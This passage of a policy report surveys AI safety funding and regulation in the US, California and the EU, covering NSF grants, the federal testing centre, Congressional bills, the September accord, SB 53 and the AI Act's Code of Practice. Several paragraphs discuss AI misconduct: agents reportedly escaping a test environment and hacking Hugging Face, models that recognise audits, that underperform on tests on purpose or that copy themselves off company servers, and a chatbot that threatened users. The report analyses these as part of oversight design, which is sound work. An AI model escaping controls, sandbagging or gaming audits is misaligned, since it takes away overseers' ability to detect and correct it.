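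Britain will have a chance to give such evidence a formal role in 2027, when it leads the G20. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. The Commons committee is separately collecting evidence on a global convention. An agreement with binding standards could copy the Montreal Protocol and require governments to review those standards whenever a new edition of the report appeared.

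## The United States: federal research money and a voluntary approach

The US government began funding AI safety research more than two years before Britain's Alignment Project. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, invited proposals for AI systems that stay safe in extreme situations. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) names two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

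The first round gave $10.9m to 11 projects, about $1m each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to the programme, equal to nearly half of that total. One of the projects listed by ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, uses distributional reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to get the best result on average. The distributional kind also tracks how much results vary, so a delivery robot could learn to avoid a shortcut that is usually quick but occasionally puts it in the path of a train.

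NSF set a second deadline in January 2024 and has since archived the programme, so a university that wanted to build a research group around it had two chances to apply. The $20m that Shulman and Thornley give for 2023 probably covers both rounds, since NSF announced only $10.9m in awards from the first.

### What followed the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability and robustness, partly because developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer. It recommended a programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency, with help from NSF and the government's AI testing centre. The plan did not include a budget.

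The closest match is AI Forge, a joint forum of DARPA and NSF. Nearly a year after the plan, the organisers were still asking universities to describe their expertise. Granted AI, a grant-writing service, reported that AI Forge would launch in summer 2026 and offer several grants a year of about $750,000 to $3m, each lasting up to a year. That is very little time for the harder problems in interpretability. Only universities could apply, and they would have to share what they developed as open source, which suits research meant as a public good.

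Far more money is going into the use of AI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the pledge came when total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027.

The testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an exception to the cuts. The administration's 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding from $11m to $28m while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, according to slides by NIST (2026). The stated aims of the increase include "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", so it is unclear how much of the extra $17m would pay for research on long-term risks.

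### A testing centre that stopped publishing

The centre has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

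Its leadership has changed even faster. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre receives $10m a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

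Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The second group has a point, since the centre did not have a large budget even when it was further from the White House. AISI is also close to ministers, but it still publishes research, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers say. The American critics warn of a danger and do not cite an altered report, but outsiders could hardly detect one now. A test result that only the White House sees is also no longer a public good, because a hospital cannot consult it before buying an AI system and a state legislature cannot base a law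 on it.

Publication would also make the government's decisions easier to judge. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a powerful new Anthropic model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that whether this was wise depends on whom one believes about how serious a vulnerability was. The episode also showed that the American approach is not entirely voluntary. The government can suddenly restrict a model under a law written for other purposes, and no AI safety law specifies in advance what would trigger this.

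Intelligence agencies are taking a larger role in overseeing AI. An executive order at the start of June called for the National Security Agency to lead voluntary tests of new models' hacking abilities. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). These agencies have expertise and secure computers that the centre lacks, but they are used to keeping their findings secret.

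### Twenty million dollars or a hundred million

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation sets out what the programme may do and how much it may receive, and an appropriation provides the money. For 2026, the appropriations agreement gave NIST a minimum of $55m for AI research and a maximum of $10m for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service.

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20m a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed an amendment to raise the sum to $100m, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian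 Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

| Proposal | Yearly sum for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10m | Law |
| House bill, for 2027–2032 | $20m | Approved in committee |
| Administration's 2027 request | $28m | Request to Congress |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100m | Withdrawn |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, for 2027–2029 | $100m plus fees | Discussion draft |

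The committee approved less than the administration had requested. Obernolte admitted that nobody can say exactly what the centre needs. The amendment would have added $480m over six years. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions about the value of lives and discounting, even lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 1.4 million would justify that cost.

The same committee voted 29–0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The programme began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Obernolte worried that without it, only large companies could do advanced AI research.

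None of this guarantees money for 2027. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but on 12 November the Senate's spending bill for these agencies was still a draft awaiting committee debate (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NSF and NIST in general terms. When Congress misses its deadline, agencies usually run on temporary extensions of the previous year's budget, which would leave the centre at about $10m.

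### Federal rules in exchange for state rules

The $100m figure had appeared three weeks before the committee met, in a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. The 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combines research funding with binding rules for frontier AI companies and a three-year block on state laws that regulate how companies develop AI.

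The rules would apply mainly to developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that these companies would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Auditors licensed by the centre would check whether each company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Violations could cost up to $1m a day.

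Research and regulation would support each other in much of this scheme. The centre could revoke the licence of an auditor that used obsolete methods, and it would need research to know which methods were obsolete. The audits would also give companies a reason to buy better tests. The centre could charge auditors and large developers fees, which would work like a small industry levy. The draft would also create facilities for testing AI and offer prizes for research, including work on interpretability.

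The draft therefore mainly trades state regulation for federal regulation and research. This is a better offer than the one Obernolte supported in 2025, a moratorium that according to Bullock would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". But the draft would replace at least one binding rule with voluntary standards. California requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would override part of this law and have NIST develop the voluntary standards.

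OpenAI proposed a similar trade two days before the draft appeared. According to a think tank's commentary (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the leading state safety laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. A company may have honest reasons to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but it may also expect Congress to tighten them more slowly than California would.

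Obernolte says the draft would protect Americans while promoting innovation. Trahan was partly responding to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that spring. Bullock, who studies AI law, considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed. If companies choose and pay their own auditors and nobody sets standards, he expects the auditors to compete to be the least demanding. Commerce officials could write detailed rules to prevent this, drawing on experience that no state agency has. Bullock also thinks the government should start building expertise now, because it may need to regulate much more strictly within a few years.

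Bullock would still vote against the draft as written, because its block on state laws is too broad. It covers laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase new to American law. Courts have often looked at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Courts might likewise strike down a law to protect children from harmful chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worries even more that the block would prevent laws that states might otherwise pass before 2030, as AI becomes more dangerous.

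Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns a minimum standard into a maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its block on state laws, according to the same article, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opposition also comes from the other direction, as the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected the draft to fail.

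The block on the states is also more secure than the funding. If the draft became law, the block would last three years, but the $100m a year would only be an authorisation, and a later Congress could appropriate $10m. The centre would then have to license auditors, write rules and keep up with the science on a tenth of the intended money, plus any fees it collected. One way to make the bargain fairer would be to make the block depend on Congress providing the funds.

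Since June the sponsors have introduced parts of the package separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act of 23 July as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. The bill covers audits and incident reports. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), it would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Splitting the package lets Congress pass the popular research measures and leave the binding rules for later.

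Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then take over the majority, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump, Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised "robust internal controls" and outside audits of whether the controls work. Each company would also set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The companies also agreed to guard against AI gaining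 unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). He said he would appoint about ten people to oversee it. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Both the accord and the draft rely on outside auditors, but they differ in who would see the results and what would happen if a company ignored them.

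| | September accord | Obernolte and Trahan's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Any independent auditor | An auditor licensed by the centre |
| Who receives the reports | A committee of the company's board | The centre, and state attorneys general who ask for them |
| Penalty for violations | None | Up to $1m a day for breaking the safety rules |

Bullock thinks even the draft leaves it unclear whether a company would have to do anything if a licensed auditor found its safeguards inadequate. Under the accord, a board could keep the same finding private.

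The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Like DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs, this sets no date and does not specify what evidence would settle the matter. Leading companies had earlier made a voluntary promise to the Biden administration to develop AI safely. The accord could still lead to a law if audits produced evidence of what works, but Congress would have to see the results.

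Checking the accord would take research that the companies have little reason to publish. One problem is how to measure whether a control is "robust". Suppose an auditor tries 300 times to provoke an AI agent into escaping from a test environment, and it never escapes. If the true escape rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no escapes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But a company that runs a million sessions could still have thousands of escapes. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million attempts without an escape.

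That calculation also assumes that the AI cannot distinguish an audit from ordinary use. Public research on this question, such as the ELLIS Institute's project, would help auditors judge how far to trust an audit that finds no dangerous behaviour. Better interpretability could also let auditors look inside a model for signs of such behaviour without waiting for a rare event.

Auditing firms also need to be tested. A public laboratory could train AI models with deliberate flaws, mix them with sound ones, and see which firms could tell them apart. If it published the results, companies would find it harder to defend hiring a firm that missed most of the flaws. Delaney and colleagues found only one company paper on building flawed models to study, so this work probably needs public money. CAISSI could do it without access to any company's unreleased models, though it would have to start publishing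 again.

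## California: an expert report between a veto and a law

California already has the kind of law that the federal draft would block. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest frontier AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked researchers for advice before signing this one.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have made developers write a safety plan before training a frontier model, keep the ability to shut it down, and assess its risks before release. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee developers. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to the Assembly Committee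 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill. CalMatters reported that he also argued SB 1047 would hold back innovation.

Newsom then turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) scheduled a draft report for early 2025 and a final version by that summer. The group published the final report on schedule, on 17 June 2025. On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a new bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047.

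The study ordered after California's veto had a deadline, and a law followed within four months, whereas the acid rain researchers worked for ten years. A politician may order a study after a veto to bury the subject. That did not happen here, but California lost a year, and the second bill was much weaker than the first.

### Who wrote the report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has 23 authors: 14 at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at the Carnegie Endowment. They wrote it in a personal capacity, and neither the report nor the group's earlier update names a funder. If their employers kept paying their salaries as usual, private institutions bore most of the cost. The state asked for this research but may not have paid for much of it.

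Some of the report's authors also had business interests in AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises a 2024 article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. A note later added to the article acknowledged unlisted affiliations without specifying them. Two of the five, Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which lists them only under Stanford. The report recommended new duties for AI companies, so there is little sign that these interests softened it, but legislators should have been able to judge that for themselves.

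The California report contains no new experiments. Its account of AI risks relies mainly on the *International AI Safety Report* and adds newer test results from AI companies and other researchers. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The report also uses an index that scores developers on how much they disclose. In 2024 the developers averaged 31% for information on how they reduce risks and 15% for information on how their models affect people after release.

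Much of the rest of the report draws on history, comparing AI with tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, and more briefly with pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Energy companies' own scientists, for instance, had forecast global warming fairly accurately while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should not rely on a company's account of its own risks.

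They also argue that a sound prediction counts as evidence. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. This idea of evidence was broader than Newsom's veto message had suggested, and it allowed the authors to recommend action on dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. The historical cases are the weakest part of the argument, because the authors chose them. Some readers of the draft complained that it left out policies that had failed.

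### What the law took from the report

The opening findings of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mention the report twice and copy several of its principles almost word for word. In the report, one of these principles lists three ways to increase transparency: protecting whistleblowers, having outsiders evaluate AI models, and sharing information with the public. The bill's version omits outside evaluations, and the law does not require them.

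The copied sentences prove only that someone in the legislature had read the report. Many of its recommendations were not new to Wiener, whose SB 1047 had included similar provisions. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists annual audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster among the vetoed bill's provisions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California report (June 2025) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
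|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Safety plans | Disclosure of safety, security, testing, data sources and effects on society | Safety plans and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protection, perhaps including contractors | Protection for employees who work on serious risks |
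| Independent testing | Annual audits | Outside testing, with legal protection for the testers | No duty to have any |
| Limits on release | Ban on unreasonably risky models | No position | None |
| Public computing | Planned | Outside its scope | Planned, if the legislature pays for it |

The law's transparency rules cover three of the five areas the report recommended. Companies with more than $500m in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. The law does not require these companies to disclose how their models affect people after release or where they get their data, although another Californian law partly covers data sources.

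SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan. The attorney general can fine a company up to $1m for breaking its own plan, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. For example, a company that commits to 500 hours of testing can break the law by stopping at 400, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" probably cannot.

The law's rules on reporting incidents follow the report closely. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports, and the legislature made it very narrow. A loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, whereas financial damage was enough in the July draft. The harm was digital when OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so such an escape would probably count only if the agents had deceived the company to get round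 its controls, and in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Existing laws often protect whistleblowers only if they report a legal violation. The report suggested broader protection, because a company could do something very dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 provides this, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on the older, more general law, and SB 53 adds no protection for contractors.

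The law departs most from the report on independent testing. Bommasani and colleagues considered such testing essential, and noted that many companies' terms of service let them ban researchers who look for flaws without permission. They discussed a legal safe harbour for these researchers, which more than 350 AI researchers and advocates had called for in 2024, but SB 53 does not include one. A company must say how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but it may lawfully report that they took no part. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, impose duties broadly similar to California's, but Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026.

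The report's influence is clearest in a less noticed part of the law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how hard that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The report proposes nearly the same three tests for any threshold.

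However, the legislature did not follow some of the report's advice on how to set the threshold. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes the full set of duties only on developers above the revenue limit. A start-up with a frontier model and $400m in revenue therefore does not need a safety plan. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against relying on computing power alone, because models can become more capable without using more of it in training. They also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies can build powerful models.

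### Research and lobbying

SB 53 was a whistleblower bill when the state Senate passed it on 28 May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, it also required safety plans, reports on new models and incident reports. An Assembly committee then added annual audits from 2030 and the 24-hour deadline for urgent incidents, and credited these changes to the report.

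The report therefore seems to have brought back parts of SB 1047 in a milder form. Wiener may have wanted them all along and waited for the governor's own experts to recommend them. If so, the report still had political influence, because it made the ideas easier for Newsom to accept, even though Wiener learned nothing new from it.

By September, legislators had cut the bill again "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They removed the audits and the protection for contractors, raised the revenue limit from $100m to $500m, and reduced the maximum fine from $10m to $1m. Opponents included Chamber of Progress, the technology coalition that now wants Congress to set safety standards, while Anthropic supported the bill. The evidence had changed little since July, so lobbying explains these cuts better than research does.

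The Office of the Governor of California (2025) called SB 53 "responsive to the recommendations in the report". Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said more cautiously that it "moves us towards" their principles. Both had reason to stress the connection, and Newsom in particular needed to explain why he had signed one bill and vetoed the other. The drafts support the connection on reporting and reviews. But the report took no position on the biggest difference between the two bills, which is that SB 53 never stops a company from releasing a dangerous model.

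### What SB 53 offers researchers

The law also provides for CalCompute, a state-owned cloud computing service that would give researchers cheaper access to computing power. A group of 14 people from universities, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field would design it, estimate its cost and report by 1 January 2027. But this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it, and SB 53 did not include any funding.

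It is unclear whether the legislature has appropriated the money. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists the new university spending that Newsom proposed in January 2026, including $10m for the California Institutes for Science and Innovation and nothing for CalCompute. That does not settle the question, because the design group would belong to a different state agency. If the legislature has not appropriated the money, the group has no legal basis and nobody has to meet the January deadline. If it has, California will get a plan, but building the computers will require a second, much larger appropriation.

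The companies' duties, by contrast, applied from January 2026 without that condition. If the University of California runs CalCompute, the university may accept private donations for it. AI companies would be obvious donors, and their money would raise the same questions about independence as their gifts to Britain's Alignment Project.

For now, researchers gain more from what the companies must publish. A company that makes an important change to its safety plan has 30 days to publish the new version and give its reasons. A researcher could use these notices to check whether companies tend to loosen their plans shortly before launching a new model. That would have been difficult when publication was voluntary and a company could replace its plan without announcing the change.

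Other information will stay hidden from the public. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, though they have to describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. They also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. The July draft would have made them publish these assessments, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies, so nobody outside government will be able to compare an incident with the safety plan that failed to prevent it. Strauss and colleagues found that outsiders also lacked records of how people use AI, and SB 53 does not open these up.

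### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Newsom's veto was part of a wider argument about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has argued for keeping existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of older technology. For example, if a chatbot provides no information about poisons that a search engine would not, its marginal risk is small and a special rule for chatbots would achieve little. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster caused by human-level AI, because there are no past cases.

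Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies decide what to reveal, and Microsoft never publicly explained why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Tests catch a chatbot's insults to an ethnic group more readily than subtler prejudice in the words it associates with people. A new kind of disaster also leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

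Their main historical example is tobacco. By 1954 a large American study had found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate, and cigarette companies' private research suggested the same danger. The companies responded by funding organisations that called for more studies. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print this testimony beside a 1990 paper against action on climate change and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, with identifying words removed, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

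The similarity between the three passages is weak evidence about AI. The doctor was wrong because good studies of smoking already existed, but the members of Congress described the research of their time fairly accurately when they wrote that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. The tobacco story better supports the narrower point that a company which holds the evidence should not also decide when there is enough of it.

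Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which covers what companies may do, from process regulation, which covers how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but think it is never a reason to delay a label, because the label is how people find out what is in the food.

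Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process regulation. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks and require companies to register frontier models, have outsiders assess them, report how much computing power they use, and document how they would shut a model down. Courts could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues credited the United States with fully meeting only one of the 15 goals, the institute. SB 53 at least partly meets about half, including those on safety plans, incidents and whistleblowers, but none of the other five described here.

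Many of the goals involve paperwork, and Casper and colleagues give a good reason for this. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's worried email can cause the company to lose a lawsuit years later. A duty to keep records removes the advantage of staying silent. SB 53 only partly removes it, because a company can still avoid reporting dangers by not testing for them.

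The strongest reply is that early rules may fix mistakes in place. Once a law defines a frontier model by its computing power, companies build their compliance departments around that number, and changing it takes another political fight. Casper and colleagues answer that a poor threshold in a process rule does little harm, because at worst a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. That overlooks the possibility that a threshold will miss dangerous models. If developers learn to build such models with less computing power, the models will fall below the threshold and the law will produce no evidence about the cases that matter most. SB 53's yearly review should help, but it only lets the Department of Technology recommend a new definition, whereas the July draft would have let the attorney general adopt one.

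Waiting can also make mistakes harder to correct. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were warning about computer crime in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues use this history to argue for building in safety early.

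The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article, with Rishi Bommasani as first author, which said that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. A year later Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, whose recommendations on disclosure, outside testing and incidents closely resemble Casper and colleagues' list. The two sides still disagree mainly about when to limit what companies may release, and SB 53 postpones that question.

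### Who brings evidence to regulators

If rules should follow evidence, it matters who supplies the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what people cite when American federal agencies ask for comments on possible AI rules. The researchers found 40 such requests from ten agencies, which had drawn 13,698 comments. They had 2,664 left after removing very short comments, near-identical ones from mass campaigns, and files they could not process.

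The researchers used a language model to identify the sources cited in each comment. In a check on 101 comments that they had labelled by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and compared citations across kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length. In the table, 1 means as many citations as a business would make in a comment of the same length.

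| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited over three times as many legal sources as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations.

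The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies have done in public health debates, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 accounted for 55% of the self-citation. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

These results are evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least through public comments. Tran and colleagues go further, arguing that the scarcity of citations "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a way to delay regulation. The study does not support so strong a claim, because it did not check whether the companies that cited little were the ones that had called for more evidence, and because a company may have good evidence without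 citing any. For example, an AI developer that described its own unpublished safety tests in detail would have scored zero.

The researchers also did not examine whether a source supported the claim it accompanied, or what was on the websites. They could not tell whether any of the sources changed a regulator's mind, since many of the requests have not led to a rule. Companies also make their case in other ways, including private lobbying and testimony to Congress. In California, the audits were dropped from SB 53 after companies and their associations objected, which a count of citations would not have shown.

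## The European Union: research to apply a law already passed

California's governor waited for an expert report before he signed a law on frontier AI, but the European Union (EU) passed its law first. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to test their most advanced models for dangers that nobody had agreed how to measure, and the EU has since been paying researchers to work out how.

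### What the Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for AI models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the many products that other companies build on the model. A popular model that could teach amateurs to make a nerve agent would qualify.

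Nobody can measure this directly, so the Act uses computing power as a rough guide. It presumes that a model belongs in the group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number without a new law, as governments in the ozone treaty can tighten limits after their expert panels report. The term "general-purpose" also needed research, and the Commission says its Joint Research Centre took on a project to help clarify which models count.

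Article 55 requires companies to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | Experts publish a code explaining how to comply |
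| August 2025 | The duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| January 2026 | Contractors start developing tests for the Commission |
| August 2026 | The Commission can start enforcing the duties |
| August 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |

During the first year, a company that ignored the duties broke the law but faced no fine. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, and make companies restrict or withdraw them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €40bn, the maximum fine would be €1.2bn.

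### From the Act to a test

Article 55 does not mention loss of control over AI, although many researchers consider it one of the most serious dangers. The Code of Practice provides the detail. Companies can sign and follow the Code to show that they are obeying the Act, until a formal technical standard replaces the Code. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

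The drafters missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 (Euronews, 2025). They finished ten weeks later, which left companies about three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

The Code names four risks that every company with such a model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines the last as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A company that signs the safety chapter then has to:

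1. describe how this could happen, for instance by an AI agent copying itself to a server outside the company;
2. decide in advance how much risk it will accept, if possible in terms of abilities it can measure;
3. test the model with the best current methods, and guard against the model deliberately doing badly;
4. bring in outside testers, with some exceptions;
5. add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is above the limit;
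6. report the results and its reasoning to the AI Office.

The second and third steps are the hardest. Suppose an agent has to do four things to escape, and separate tests show that it succeeds at them 80%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that it manages all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.2%. But an agent that succeeds at the hardest step may also succeed at the others, and then the chance could be as high as 10%. A company with a 5% limit could not tell whether the model had passed. Testing the whole sequence at once would settle it if the test environment could hold the agent, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026.

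Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in a job notice in early 2026 that models of loss-of-control risk were "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological weapons. The EU law required standardised tests while researchers were still working out what to test. The Code lets companies set their own limits, as California's law does, but the AI Office has more power than California over a company that promises too little, because it can order stronger safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious concerns.

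### What the AI Office buys

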